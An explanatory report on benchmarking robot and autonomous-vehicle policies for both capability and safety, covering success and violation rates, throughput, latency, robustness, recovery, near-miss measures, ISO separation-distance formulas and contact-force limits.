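# Measuring capability and safety together in robot and autonomous-vehicle benchmarks

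## What does it mean to measure capability and safety together?

A robot benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare the programs that control robots. Most benchmarks measure capability, usually as the share of tasks the robot finishes. To measure safety as well, researchers must record what the robot does to people and objects during the task. The problem is much the same for factory arms, mobile robots, humanoids, driverless cars and the systems that keep aircraft apart.

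A robot arm putting a bottle on a shelf can slam it into the shelf and still leave it standing in the right place. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why it adds safety scoring to two existing benchmarks, whose main score depends only on whether the robot reached the goal before time ran out. Under that score, the episode counts as a success, just as it would if the arm had set the bottle down gently. In a small trial with a low-cost physical arm, the researchers also filmed a packet of butter turning in the gripper's fingers while the arm shifted a neighbouring object. The butter still ended up in the right box, so the trial counted as a success.

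### The basic terms

A policy is the program that controls the arm by turning what the robot senses into actions. Many recent arm policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. An episode, also called a rollout, is one attempt at a task, which ends in success, failure or at the time limit. The goal condition is the test that decides success, typically a statement about where things are at the end, such as "the bottle is on the shelf". The success rate is the share of episodes that meet the goal condition. For a driverless car, an episode might be one drive along a set route, with arrival as the goal condition.

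A violation is an event in which a measured quantity crosses a stated safety limit. Fan and colleagues, for example, set the limit on contact force at 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram object. Contacts of 201 and 500 newtons each add one to a plain count of violations, while a contact of 199 newtons adds nothing.

A near miss is an event without contact in which the margin in time or distance fell below a stated limit. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes such margins in its scoring. It computes a score for each hazard, for instance the arm's distance from a hot surface minus the smallest distance allowed. A score below zero is a violation, a score from zero up to a second threshold is a warning, and anything higher is safe. If the smallest allowed distance is 5 centimetres and the warning zone extends 5 centimetres further, an arm that passes the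 hot surface at 7 centimetres has had a near miss but committed no violation. A pass at 3 centimetres without contact is both a near miss and a violation. A close pass can therefore count as a violation only if the benchmark's designers set a minimum distance. Traffic research has long used a similar gradation. *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective* (1998) treats ordinary road behaviour, serious conflicts and accidents as one continuum of events with differing severity.

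A violation or a near miss doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. The natural source of terms for injury is ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machines. In a draft revision of the standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A moving robot arm is a hazard, and a person who reaches into its workspace is in a hazardous situation. If the arm hits the person's hand and breaks a finger, the blow is the hazardous event and the broken finger is the harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

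The draft is unsettled. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that a vote on the second version failed in October 2025 and that a third version went out for comment in August 2026. But the definition of risk is much older. It also appears in *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) vocabulary that traces it to a 1999 guide.

The ISO draft covers harm to people but not damage to property. The simulated kitchens and tabletops of Fan and colleagues contain no people, so the robot arm can damage only furniture, other objects and itself. To cover robot benchmarks, the rest of this report counts such damage as harm too, which makes it even more important to say how bad each kind of harm is.

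Severity is how bad the harm from an event is, or would be. Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there was, counted in distance, hours, tasks or encounters. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates why a hazard alone does not determine the risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowing boat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth.

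### Expected harm

These pieces fit into one formula. For each type of event i, multiply the exposure by the probability of the event per unit of exposure and by its severity, then add up the results:

**Expected harm = Σᵢ (exposureᵢ × probability per unit of exposureᵢ × severityᵢ)**

*Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (Nilsson, 2004) gives the road-safety version, in which the expected number of injured people equals exposure, times accidents per unit of exposure, times injured people per accident. The middle terms cancel, so the equation is trivially true, but it is useful because different remedies act on different factors. Making fewer journeys reduces only exposure, whereas changing speed alters both the chance of an accident and its consequences. Nilsson also complains that analysts often compute a risk and then leave the exposure figure they used out of the report.

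A hypothetical robot hands objects to people 10,000 times a year. The numbers below are invented, and the severity points use an arbitrary scale on which a light bump scores 1.

| Event | Probability per handover | Expected events per year | Severity points per event | Expected harm per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light bump | 1 in 200 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Pinched finger | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
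| Blow to the head | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 |

The total is 140 points a year. Doubling the number of handovers would double it to 280, even with the same policy. Blows to the head contribute as much to the total as all the bumps together, although one robot would cause only about one a century. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would cause about ten a year.

The example also shows the problem with relying on the total. Bumps and head injuries each contribute 50 points, but hardly anyone would call them equivalent. Kaplan and Garrick object more generally that the phrase "probability times consequence" is misleading, and they prefer "probability and consequence". They define a risk as a whole list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage, so the expected value is only the mean of that list. Their objection seems right, and it is a reason to publish the rows of such a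 table along with the sum. (Value at risk and conditional value at risk, discussed later, are attempts to describe the worst outcomes in the list directly.) The formula is still the best guide to what a safety measurement has to supply, and later sections examine each factor in turn.

Each factor also combines several details. In the ISO draft, for instance, the probability of harm depends on exposure, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether the person can avoid or limit the injury. A slow arm that a nurse sees coming and a fast one that swings round from behind may strike at the same place but differ in how likely they are to hurt her. The formula includes that difference in its second factor, the probability of harm.

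### The four outcomes of an episode

Success and violation are separate yes-or-no facts about an episode, so there are four possible combinations. A scene in *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them. The instruction is to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a white bottle is leaning on the can.

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal reached** | *Safe success:* the arm moves the bottle to a stable place, then puts the can on the plate | *Unsafe success:* the arm takes the can, the bottle falls, and the can ends up on the plate |
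| **Goal not reached** | *Safe failure:* the arm stops before it disturbs anything | *Unsafe failure:* the arm takes the can, the bottle falls, and the can never reaches the plate |

Every episode falls into exactly one cell. A success-only benchmark merges the two cells in each row. Merging the bottom row matters too, because it treats a robot that gives up harmlessly the same as one that fails and breaks things, even though only the second is dangerous. Policies differ a good deal in how often they fail unsafely. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, unsafe failures made up 15% of all episodes for the strongest of four policies and 37% for the weakest.

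Publishing a success rate alongside a violation rate is not enough, because the two rates do not show how many successful episodes included a violation. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 episodes and commits a violation in 20. Only 10 episodes failed, so at least 10 of the 20 episodes with violations must have been successes, and all 20 could have been.

| Outcome | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
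|---|---:|---:|
| Safe success | 80 | 70 |
| Unsafe success | 10 | 20 |
| Safe failure | 0 | 10 |
| Unsafe failure | 10 | 0 |

Both columns have the same 90 successes and the same 20 violating episodes. Yet in one the robot does the job properly 80 times and in the other 70, and every failure is dangerous in the first and harmless in the second. In general, with S successes and V violating episodes out of N, the number U of unsafe successes obeys

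**max(0, S + V − N) ≤ U ≤ min(S, V)**

The range can be far wider than in this example. Luo and colleagues measured an average success rate of 33.74% and an average violation rate of 69.66% across four policies given ordinary instructions. Based on those two rates alone, unsafe successes could make up anywhere from 3.4% to 33.7% of episodes. The measured share was 23.90%, so safe successes made up 9.84% of episodes.

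Multiplying the two rates gives the correct share of unsafe successes only if violations are equally common among successes and failures. In the invented example, it would give 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 unsafe successes in 100. For the SafeStage averages, multiplying happens to come close (23.5%), but it fails badly for one policy that Fan and colleagues ran through 200 tabletop episodes. With 69.5% success and 14.5% violations, multiplication gives about 20 unsafe successes, but there were none because every violation occurred in a failed episode.

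This is easy to remedy by reporting a third figure, such as the rate of unsafe success. The four counts add up to a known total, so three independent figures are enough to work out the whole table. The evaluator already has the third figure if the software stores whether each episode succeeded and whether it was safe, not just the two averages.

Luo and colleagues point out that a violation rate on its own is also inadequate because a policy can keep it low by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. An arm that never moves would usually have a violation rate of zero. The four-outcome table makes this problem visible because all the arm's episodes fall in the cell for safe failures.

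In these labels, "safe" means only that no measured quantity crossed its limit. A benchmark that doesn't measure temperature can count a run as a safe success even if the robot scorched a tablecloth. Fan and colleagues therefore describe their safety rate as compliance with the rules that apply to each task, "not certified physical safety".

### Benchmarks, certificates and operating records

Certification differs from benchmarking. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A certificate can establish that a machine met given requirements when the certifier examined it. It does not rank two machines that both pass, and it does not cover hazards that the requirements omit. If the maker retrains a learned policy after certification,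 it is unclear how far the assurance still applies.

A benchmark is a repeatable comparison. Luo and colleagues ran each policy on the same 97 tasks, ten times from each of three fixed starting scenes per task, so differences in the scores are evidence of differences between whole systems, including each policy's own camera inputs. The test cannot measure the rate of harm in a real kitchen, because every SafeStage task contains a hazard by design and at least one direct but unsafe way to reach the goal. The violation rate of about 70% applies to these staged tasks, and real chores may present such hazards often or almost never. In the formula, a benchmark helps estimate the second factor, under conditions its designers chose, but does not measure real exposure.

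Only a record from real operation can fill that gap. If the operator has counted hours, kilometres or tasks as well as injuries, the record gives an actual rate of harm for that machine and software in the places where it worked. It is poorly suited to comparing policies, because two fleets seldom face the same conditions. It also measures rare events poorly. The ISO draft warns designers that a short or empty accident history "should not be taken as a presumption of a low risk". For example, with an expected 0.01 blows to the head per year, a single handover robot has about a 90% chance of working for ten years without one, although these blows account for more than a third of its expected harm.

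## Which measures of capability should be reported?

Every cell of the four-outcome table depends on what counts as reaching the goal. Even under the same definition, two robot arms that finish the same share of tasks may differ in how long they take or how well they perform after someone moves the furniture. Each of the usual measures captures one such difference but gives misleading results in some cases.

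### Completion

The success rate treats each episode as all or nothing, so an arm that packs nine snacks out of ten scores the same as one that never touches them. It also leaves out mistakes made on the way to the goal, such as slamming a bottle down. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) shows an episode that counts as a success although the arm dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake.

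RoboLab has 120 simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm has to pick up objects and put them somewhere. RoboLab tested five policies, running each task ten times. The policies had been trained only on data from real robot arms, so none had practiced in the simulator. The best policy, a VLA model called π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 28.0% of episodes. The other four succeeded in between 3.4% and 15.5%.

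To distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, the benchmark also gives credit for partial progress. It divides a task into n subtasks and each subtask into events, such as grasping an object and releasing it over the target:

**Score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / n**

Here s is the credit earned in a subtask, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight, which is 1 unless the evaluator changes it. On complex tasks π0.5 succeeded only 13.5% of the time but scored 0.44. On simple tasks it succeeded 29.7% of the time but scored 0.39, so the scores alone would suggest that it was better at complex tasks. This is probably because long tasks have more small steps that the robot can complete before something fails. Partial credit can also reward a robot for stopping at a point that is worse than not starting, such as when it lights the hob but never puts the pan on it.

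The equivalent for a driverless car is route completion, the distance driven along the planned route divided by the route's length. A car that gets stuck nine-tenths of the way along each of ten routes averages 90%. A car that completes nine routes and never starts the tenth also averages 90%, although only this second car reaches any of its destinations.

Researchers who study indoor navigation often use success weighted by path length (SPL), which takes account of detours:

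**SPL = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)**

Success weighted by path length (SPL) is the average of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ) over N episodes, where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible path and p is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches its goal by a 12.5-metre path when 10 metres would have been enough scores 0.8. It gets the same score if the 10-metre path brushes past someone's chair and it took the longer one to give the person room. SPL also ignores time, so standing in a doorway for ten minutes doesn't lower a robot's score. Yang and colleagues record the length of the arm's path and treat shorter paths as generally better, which can similarly penalise an arm for going round a glass instead of over it.

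### Time

A failed episode has no finishing time, so it is tempting to average completion time over the successes alone. This can make an unreliable policy look quick. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, timed successes in this way on a two-armed robot. When they placed a dish and sponge at random instead of in familiar positions, the success rate of a policy called ACT at cleaning the dish fell from 86% to 36%. Its average time stayed at 13 seconds. On a harder task, unzipping a bag, ACT took 16 seconds and the VLA model π0 took 25, which makes ACT look like the better choice until one sees that it succeeded 22% of the time and π0 67%. (The 67% is approximate, since it does not match any whole number out of the stated 50 trials.)

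Throughput avoids this bias because failed attempts use up time too:

**Throughput = number of successes / total time of all attempts**

If every failed attempt to open the bag lasted 60 seconds (an invented figure), ACT would open about 16 bags an hour and π0 about 66. The total time should include any time the robot spends waiting for its model, as in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026).

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, calculated throughput for six ways of running π0.5 on a pair of real robot arms folding T-shirts. The best method succeeded in 29 of 30 trials and folded 47.3 shirts an hour, while the worst succeeded in 18 and folded 16.2. The success rates differ by a factor of 1.6 and the throughputs by nearly 3. The exact throughputs are somewhat uncertain because the formula averages time over all trials, but a later comparison labels the same times as those of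 successful trials. This hardly matters for the best method but could affect the figure for the worst, which failed 12 times.

Throughput doesn't show how often a robot fails. A robot that makes 60 attempts an hour and fails half of them has the same throughput as one that makes 30 and fails none. If each failure breaks a plate, the first robot breaks 30 plates an hour.

### Latency

Latency is the delay between an event and the robot's response to it. *PhyAI* (2026) divides the delay into five parts, up to the moment when the arm's controller accepts new commands:

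**Latency = observation + transfer + queueing + inference + actuation**

Inference is the model's computing time. Transfer is the communication time between the robot and the computer that runs the model, and queueing is the wait if that computer is busy. Wu and colleagues measured several stages on a physical robot, including the arm's response after it received a command.

| Stage | Mean delay (milliseconds) |
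|---|---:|
| Capturing the camera image | 17.7 |
| Getting the image to the computer | 32.8 |
| Model inference | 61.6 |
| Arm starting to follow the command | 15.3 |
| Sum | 127.4 |

The summed latency leaves out network and queueing delays, so the real latency is higher. The model accounts for less than half of the sum. A faster version of the model cut inference time by 64%, to 22.0 milliseconds, but this reduces the summed latency by only 31%.

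The control period adds a further delay. A controller accepts commands at fixed intervals, so a result that arrives between two of them has to wait for the next. As *FASTER* (2026) explains, the inference delay rounds up to a whole number of periods. With a control period of 50 milliseconds, an inference time of 61.6 milliseconds causes a delay of 100 milliseconds. Faster inference would not shorten that delay unless it took 50 milliseconds or less, which would halve it.

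Many simulated benchmarks hide the effects of slow decisions. According to *RAVEL* (2026), two popular ones, LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0, freeze the simulated world while the policy computes. A model that needs ten seconds for each decision can then succeed as often as one that needs ten milliseconds. This is reasonable for comparing manipulation skill separately from speed, but the results describe a robot that reacts instantly. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) describes a remedy for RoboTwin in which the simulated clock keeps running, the robot receives each output only after the model's real delay has passed, and it carries out its earlier commands in the meantime.

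Letting time pass while a model computes its next action makes little difference if nothing in the scene moves. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore set objects in LIBERO moving and added controlled delays, with 200 episodes for each condition. With almost stationary objects, a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points. When π0.5 had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimetres per second, a 100-millisecond delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

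Delay does harm in two ways. First, the robot acts on an old picture. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 centimetres, and the bowl has to land within about 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. The same calculation gives the extra distance a robot needs to keep from a person. Second, many robots stand still while they wait for the model, so they fall behind a moving target. In tests of *vla.cpp* (2026), software for running VLA models, a real arm paused to wait for each batch of commands. It executed 17.7 commands per second with the shortest round-trip delay, 111 milliseconds, and 5.0 with the longest, about 3.7 seconds. Keeping the arm moving during inference can help. With a 200-millisecond delay, it raised π0.5's success rate at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%.

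The success rate of a robot that uses a remote model depends partly on the network, and a more powerful computer does not help if the delay is too long. Wen and colleagues simulated the bowl task at a slightly lower speed with the delays of different set-ups, using the best settings for each. A processor on the robot, with a delay of 73 milliseconds, gave 84.5% success. A nearby server reached over Wi-Fi had a delay of 38 milliseconds and gave 95.0%, whereas a stronger processor reached over a slow cloud connection had a delay of 218 milliseconds and gave 41.5%.

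The average delay can look acceptable even when a robot regularly freezes. Suppose 98 of every 100 cycles take 40 milliseconds and the other two take a full second. The mean is 59 milliseconds, well within a 100-millisecond control period, yet about ten times a minute the robot goes a second without new commands. Robots can often tolerate small delays but not large ones. In simulated tasks reported in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026), the completion rate stayed near 88% at up to five times the baseline delay, then fell to 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty.

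It is better to report a high percentile together with the share of cycles that miss their deadline, as *Edge-Based QoS-Aware Adaptive Task Placement* (2026) does for the time from image capture to command. The longest gap without a command is also worth reporting, because the share of misses doesn't show whether they happened in a row. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026) allows a robot to have no action ready at up to 1% of control ticks. At 20 ticks per second, that is 12 empty ticks a minute, which might go unnoticed if spread out but would leave the arm without commands for 0.6 seconds if consecutive. The length of the test matters too. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a program that monitors an arm's actions missed none of 500 deadlines, but at ten per second that is only 50 seconds of operation.

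### Robustness and repeatability

Robustness is usually expressed as the drop in success rate between familiar conditions and changed ones. When Yang and colleagues replaced RoboLab's normal instructions with vague ones for the same tasks and scenes, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. They also varied the surroundings in two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting both a banana and a cube in a bowl. The table gives some of the success rates for π0.5 and two older models from the same company.

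| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dim light | 90.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Shadows | 100.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 95.0% | 55.0% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 62.5% | 35.0% | 17.5% |
| External camera moved | 85.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were robust to lighting, with 90–100% success, but that is true only of π0.5. Changing one thing at a time does reveal that all three models depend heavily on the exact position of the wrist camera. There is also some evidence that RoboLab's overall ranking carries over to real robots. Four policies ranked in the same order in RoboLab as in RoboArena, a real-world benchmark, although this would happen by chance one time in 24.

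*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the background, lighting, clutter and objects all at once. The policy with the best partial-progress score in standard scenes, 22.0 out of 100, scored 1.6 in the altered ones. This test is harsher, but it cannot show which change lowered the scores. The results also show how a relative drop can mislead. The policy RDT-1B fell from 0.8 to 0.3, and the policy Spatial Forcing fell from 21.3 to 7.0. Their relative drops, 65% and 67%, make RDT-1B look slightly more robust, even though it scored far lower in both settings. A relative drop should always be reported with both scores.

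Repeatability is how much a result varies when nothing is supposed to have changed. A number called a seed controls the random choices made in training and testing. Chen and colleagues trained most of their policies three times with different seeds and published the mean and standard deviation. They also repeated a full set of 180 real-world trials three times for each of three policies. The standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points, though results on individual tasks, with ten trials each, varied more. Good repeatability doesn't show that a policy is good, because a policy that always fails is also perfectly repeatable.

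### Recovery and human help

A policy that drops a cup can still succeed if it picks the cup up again. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) measures this with a recovery rate, which is the number of errors from which the policy recovered divided by the number of chances to recover. The SO-101 is a low-cost tabletop arm whose imprecise joints cause many errors. Yu and Qiu trained four policies on 100 human demonstrations of each of four tasks, then ran each policy 20 times on each task, for a total of 320 episodes on the physical arm.

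| Policy | Success rate | Recoveries / chances | Recovery rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 8 / 26 | 30.8% |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 8 / 39 | 20.5% |
| ACT | 33.75% | 2 / 31 | 6.5% |
| SmolVLA | 32.50% | 1 / 31 | 3.2% |

The overall success rates don't show the large differences between tasks. Moving a pen across the table worked in 70–95% of attempts, while sorting blocks by colour worked in 0–10%. Wall-X put a pen in a holder in 80% of attempts, compared with 65% for π0.5.

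Yu and Qiu argue that policies with similar success rates can differ substantially in recovery, but their counts give little support for this. ACT and SmolVLA differ by one recovery, and π0.5 and Wall-X each recovered 8 times. The recovery rates of π0.5 and Wall-X differ only because the evaluators recorded fewer chances to recover for π0.5, and it is unclear how they counted these chances. They define a chance as any failure event, yet they recorded only 26 chances for π0.5, which failed 35 episodes. If every failed episode counted as at least one missed chance, the recovery rate would be at most 8 in 43 (19%) for π0.5 and 8 in 47 (17%) for Wall-X. The study does show convincingly that recovery was rare for all four policies.

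Human interventions should be reported separately, for instance per hour or per 100 tasks. Yu and Qiu count an episode as a success only if nobody helped, and Zhang and colleagues count a safety stop as a failure, like a timeout. Both rules keep the success rate from being inflated, but they don't distinguish an arm that a supervisor stopped just before it hit something from one that was harmless but too slow. The intervention rate also depends on the supervisor, since a nervous one makes the robot look worse by stepping in early and an inattentive one makes it look better.

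### Reading a safety figure

A robot can keep its violation rate low by doing very little, so benchmarks must report task completion and time alongside every violation rate. The invented figures below compare two robots over 100 attempts each.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finished tasks | 90 | 30 |
| Average time per attempt | 30 s | 90 s |
| Episodes with a violation | 9 | 6 |
| Violating episodes per hour | 10.8 | 2.4 |
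| Violating episodes per 100 finished tasks | 10 | 20 |

Robot B looks safer per attempt and much safer per hour. But it would need about 333 attempts to finish 100 tasks, and 20 of those attempts would include a violation, twice as many as for Robot A. The last row is the violation rate divided by the success rate, so readers can calculate it if the evaluator publishes both. They can calculate the hourly rate only if the evaluator also publishes the average time over all attempts, including failures.

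Low capability is not evidence of safety either. In real-world trials by Chen and colleagues, a policy called DM0 completed none of its 180 attempts, and it often moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene.

Capability and safety figures should come from the same episodes. If the simulator pauses while the model computes, both figures describe a robot that reacts instantly, and the violation rate may be too low for a real robot that shares its space with moving people. Real robots often lack the sensors needed to measure safety. In *FRAME*, Wagh and Rudrasamudram present a software library with more than 15 measures of task performance, motion quality, efficiency and safety. They tested two policies on an SO-101 arm but left the safety measures for later experiments, because measuring collision rates and distances to obstacles requires contact or proximity sensing.

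## Which measures of safety should be reported?

A robot with contact and proximity sensors can record what it touched, how hard, and how close it came to other objects. The usual safety measures summarize these records. Each measure leaves out some of the information, so two episodes can score alike on one measure and very differently on another.

### Collisions

A collision is a contact that the task does not call for. The exception for required contact matters most for robot arms, which have to touch things to do their job. Fan and colleagues describe each task with tags, and their software skips any safety rule that the task requires the arm to break. For example, it ignores the limit on tilting a held object when the arm has to slide a bottle into a wine rack. But an exemption needed for one part of a two-part task covers the whole episode, so the software can miss a spill in the other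 part.

A collision count depends on how evaluators separate one collision from the next. If a robot arm touches a shelf five times in a second, that could count as one collision or five. Evaluators can settle this by counting contacts with the same object within a stated time as one collision. To compare robots that worked for different lengths of time, they also need a rate, such as collisions per hour or per 100 tasks.

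The collision count and rate do not measure how severe the collisions were. Measuring severity requires logging at least what the robot or vehicle collided with (a person, a wall, a cardboard box) and the impact speed. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car that hits a post at 10 metres per second has four times as much kinetic energy as it would at 5. Impact speed is the closing speed, so if a person walks into a stationary robot at 1.6 metres per second, the impact speed is 1.6 even though the robot's own speed is zero. Both speeds are worth recording.

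Fault is harder to record because it takes judgement. If another driver hits a driverless car from behind at a red light, better software could hardly have prevented the collision. But if evaluators count only the collisions that were the car's fault, they may leave out those it caused by braking sharply for no reason. It is better to report all collisions first, then the share in which the robot was at fault, along with the rule used to decide fault.

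The log should also continue after the first contact, so that it includes any harm that follows. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian across a street after the first contact. Its software had misread the situation, and the car pulled over instead of staying still.

### Near misses

Collisions are often too rare to show which of two policies is safer, so evaluators also measure how close the robot came to colliding. A later section discusses whether near misses predict crashes. Traffic researchers use three main measures.

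**Time to collision = gap / closing speed**

A car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. This calculation assumes that both keep their speed and course, so it misses the risk of tailgating. A car following 5 metres behind a lorry, with both travelling at 30 metres per second, has a closing speed of zero and therefore no finite time to collision, but it will probably crash if the lorry brakes hard.

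Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path at 3.0 seconds and the car reaches the same spot at 4.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Both times are observed, so calculating it requires no assumption about what would have happened. But it is undefined if one of the two never reaches the spot, as when a car brakes hard and stops 10 centimetres from the pedestrian.

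**Required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap)**

Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid contact. It captures a difference that time to collision leaves out:

| Encounter | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delivery robot approaching a person | 2 m | 1 m/s | 2 s | 0.25 m/s² |
| Car approaching stopped traffic | 40 m | 20 m/s | 2 s | 5 m/s² |

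The delivery robot can stop gently, while the car has to brake hard. The formula leaves out reaction time. If the car takes half a second to react, the gap shrinks to 30 metres and the required deceleration rises to 6.7 m/s².

All three measures describe an encounter, so the worst value in each encounter is more useful than the average over an episode in which the road was mostly empty. For robot arms, evaluators must also exclude objects the arm is supposed to touch, because time to collision falls to zero in every successful grasp.

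### Minimum separation

The smallest distance between a robot and a person is easy to understand, but it doesn't take account of speed. Safety standards for factory robots therefore compare the actual distance with a required one, called the protective separation distance. This is the distance at which the robot can still stop before it and the person meet. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people:

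**S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r**

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is approaching them at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then travels 0.15 metres during the 0.3 seconds it needs to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---:|
| S_h | Distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
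| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | given | 0.15 m |
| | **Sum before allowances** | | **0.89 m** |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensed area before the sensor detects it | depends on sensor | |
| Z_d, Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | depends on sensors | |

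*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) allows 8 centimetres for reach and 2 for each position error. With those allowances, the total in the example would be 1.01 metres.

Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. Latency, usually treated as a measure of capability, therefore also affects safety. If the robot relied on its learned policy to notice the person, with the 127-millisecond delay that Wu and colleagues measured, the 0.89 metres would increase to 0.96.

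The result also depends on the speed assumed for the person. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, say a system that cannot measure the person's speed should assume 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2.0 below. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes only 0.8 because the workspace is small. Its system takes 0.23 seconds to react and stop, so assuming 0.8 instead of 1.6 shortens the required distance by 18 centimetres. A claim that a robot kept the protective distance means little unless the evaluator publishes these inputs.

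Sensors can affect safety more than the robot itself does. Bricher and Müller tested four ways of finding people in camera images. The delay in sensing a person and slowing the robot added up to about 1.4 metres to the required distance, compared with about 5 millimetres for the delay in reading the robot's own position. At six metres from the camera, the depth error exceeded half a metre for some body parts. In certain poses, one method failed to detect the person at all, which an allowance for position error cannot cover.

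The formula still applies under the current standard, the second edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), which absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the separation formulas had moved to Annex L, a normative (binding) part of the standard. However, the standard covers only workplaces where the people allowed near the robot are working adults. It excludes household robots, robots that serve the public, and the hazards of an arm's movement on a mobile platform. A benchmark for home robots can use the formula, but passing the benchmark would not show that a robot complies with the standard.

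#### Using the required distance in a benchmark

The required distance changes with the arm's speed, so the moment of closest approach may not be the most dangerous one. In the example above, an arm moving at 1.0 metre per second with a person 0.7 metres away is 19 centimetres too close, even before allowances. If the arm then slows to 0.2 metres per second, the required distance falls to about 0.28 metres (assuming the same braking strength), and the person can come as close as 0.5 metres without a violation. Reporting only the minimum separation would give 0.5 metres and leave out the violation at 0.7 metres. A better measure is the smallest value of actual distance minus required distance, reported with the total time for which the result was negative.

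The current distance can also be misleading because the gap may go on shrinking while the robot brakes. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, therefore predict the smallest distance during a worst-case stop. The simpler method that they use for comparison turns the separation formula round to give the fastest permitted robot speed:

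**v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h**

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking deceleration, T is its reaction time, d is the current distance and C is the distance that must remain. Parma and colleagues use v_h = 1.6 m/s, a = 2.5 m/s², T = 0.15 s and C = 0.25 m. With these values, the robot may move at 1.41 m/s when the person is 2 m away, at 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away, and hardly at all at 0.5 m.

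This rule can greatly reduce productivity. In 15,000 simulated seconds, an arm that followed it completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. An arm that used the predicted distance and could swerve away from the person completed 994, although it strayed from its planned path. Reports of perfect separation should therefore also include the throughput achieved.

### Force and pressure

Some robots are meant to work so close to people that occasional contact is expected. For them, the standard limits the contact itself. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps the values from ISO/TS 15066 for 29 regions of the body. They are in Annex M, which is informative, or advisory, but the binding text refers to it. The force limits from ISO/TS 15066 include:

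| Body area | Sustained contact | Brief contact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Face | 65 N | none given |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

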